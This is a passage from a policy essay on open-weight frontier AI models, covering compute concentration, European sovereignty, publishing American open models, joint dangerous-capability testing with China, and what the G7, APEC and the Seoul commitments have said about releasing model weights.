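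Chips are harder to replace. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Chinese laboratories have built strong open-weight models without America's resources, so a consortium might manage to build one too. But most of that 10 percent is already in use, and some of it belongs to countries that would not join. The consortium would also need to keep buying foreign chips.

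Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggested to Fortune that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. Wachter doubts that closing the gap in ability is worth the cost if it is only a few percentage points. Smaller models would suit most public services, which need reliable models more than the best ones. They would not help much with the military and cybersecurity needs that worry Narayan, because an opponent may be using the best model available.

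### Publishing American open models

Democracies could also publish open models good enough to replace Chinese ones abroad. The July open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* favours a version of this strategy, as does the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argues that a country can either protect a technological advantage by restricting access or spread its technology so widely that others come to rely on it. Jamison thinks China is moving towards restriction and wants the United States to do the opposite.

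Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives the fullest argument that restricting open models would probably not slow Chinese progress but would help Chinese models spread. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed services, so they will build on whatever open models exist. Alibaba's Qwen family already has more than 200,000 derivative models. If American developers stopped publishing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, and China would gain income and influence over technical standards.

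This argument is convincing for models that are no more dangerous than what people can already download. It is much weaker for a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, because publishing it would give attackers several months of extra help. Chinese developers could also study it and use it to improve their own models.

An open American model would also answer the sovereignty objection better than a promise of access. If the United States had offered Europe a downloadable model in the spring, the Commerce Department could not have switched off the copies in June. Europe would still depend on American companies to make the next version and on the US government to let them publish it.

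Democracies could keep their best models closed, give allies access to them under clear rules, and publish models that roughly match the leading Chinese open-weight ones. The main obstacle is commercial. The leading American companies have little reason to give away models that compete with their paid services, and the other American companies that do want to publish are still catching up.

### Testing that includes China

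Only an arrangement that includes China could prevent Chinese laboratories from publishing a dangerous model while other countries withhold theirs. Amodei has called for one such arrangement, global testing.

Chinese leaders have expressed some interest in common safety measures. In the July speech that encouraged open source, Xi Jinping also called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research institute launched an initiative at a United Nations summit that month, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their ability to evaluate models. But Beijing may want cooperation mainly on terms it sets, because it is also building its own institutions. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based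 in Shanghai.

Democracies have had trouble cooperating with one another. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed its position and developers could again share unreleased models with the British, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

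The June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before release. If four countries each took 30 days and tested one after another, testing would take 120 days and use up a four-month lead. Testing at the same time, or accepting one another's results, would reduce this to 30 days.

An agreement with China would raise harder problems. A good test of biological or hacking ability contains dangerous information, so neither side would want to give its full test to the other. Chinese regulators also test models for political obedience, and democracies could not accept a shared certificate that covered both safety and censorship.

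A narrower agreement could avoid some of this. Each country would test its own companies' models for a short, agreed list of dangerous abilities. If a model exceeded a limit, its weights would stay private for a fixed period, or permanently if the dangerous ability involved biology. Neither side would have to reveal its test questions or open its laboratories.

Compliance would be unusually easy to check for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. If a Chinese company published a model that the agreement should have stopped, CAISI could discover this within weeks. That would be too late to stop that release, but it would give both governments a reason not to cheat repeatedly. This check would not cover models that an army keeps secret, so the agreement would not address Amodei's greater worry.

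Such an agreement seems unlikely at present, but even a partial one could be valuable. If China agreed only to withhold models with dangerous biological abilities, that would stop the most likely publisher outside the allied democracies in the field where a mistake could do the most harm.

### What governments have agreed in writing

No international body has agreed on a rule about whether or when developers may publish frontier weights. The most detailed joint text is the *Vision on AI Openness*, which the G7's digital ministers issued on 29 May 2026. The ministers call it a "non-binding reference", and it mostly defines terms. They use "Open Weights AI" for a model whose weights come under a true open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" for one whose licence restricts its use. Kimi K3 would be in the second category. Clearer labels would help buyers, but attackers can copy and alter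 both kinds of model.

The ministers praise openness for spreading AI and supporting research. They cite a paper on its benefits from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and say it finds that open weights can increase economic output. They add only that an assessment of openness should consider its risks, including harmful uses of civilian technology, security flaws and weak points in supply chains. They later call for future work on "potential risks presented by AI that is not fully open", including malicious use. That wording is odd, because publishing a model's training data and code as well as its weights does not make the model harder to misuse.

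The G7's leaders said even less on the subject two and a half weeks later. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks a group of cyber experts to "enhance information sharing" in light of recent frontier models, but does not mention open weights. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) concludes that the members intend to pursue both independence and cooperation at once, within a framework that excludes China.

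The network of government testing institutes has concentrated on methods. It was founded in November 2024 and has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It includes the American and British institutes but not a Chinese one. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose published weights let several countries test the same model. The G7's digital ministers want the network's help in making risk assessments easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. Any common rule would need comparable tests, but the network cannot impose such a rule.

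The AI summits have produced one commitment that directly concerns release. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below them. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. The promise is voluntary and each company chooses its own thresholds, so Z.ai could publish GLM-5.3 without clearly breaking it. Still, at least one leading Chinese publisher has accepted in principle that some models should not be released. China also signed the 2025 Paris declaration in favour of open-source AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

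The United States and China agreed on wording about open-source models at a meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) on 23 July 2026, a day after the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. APEC's digital ministers encouraged members to "support open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance" while "respecting security, data protection and intellectual property rights". A separate APEC forum on AI repeated the same wording the next day.

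China could present this as support for open source, and the United States could point to intellectual property and security. The ministers did not define "strong security assurance" or say who should check it. An agreed definition that required testing for dangerous abilities before publication would be a first version of the common rule Amodei wants.
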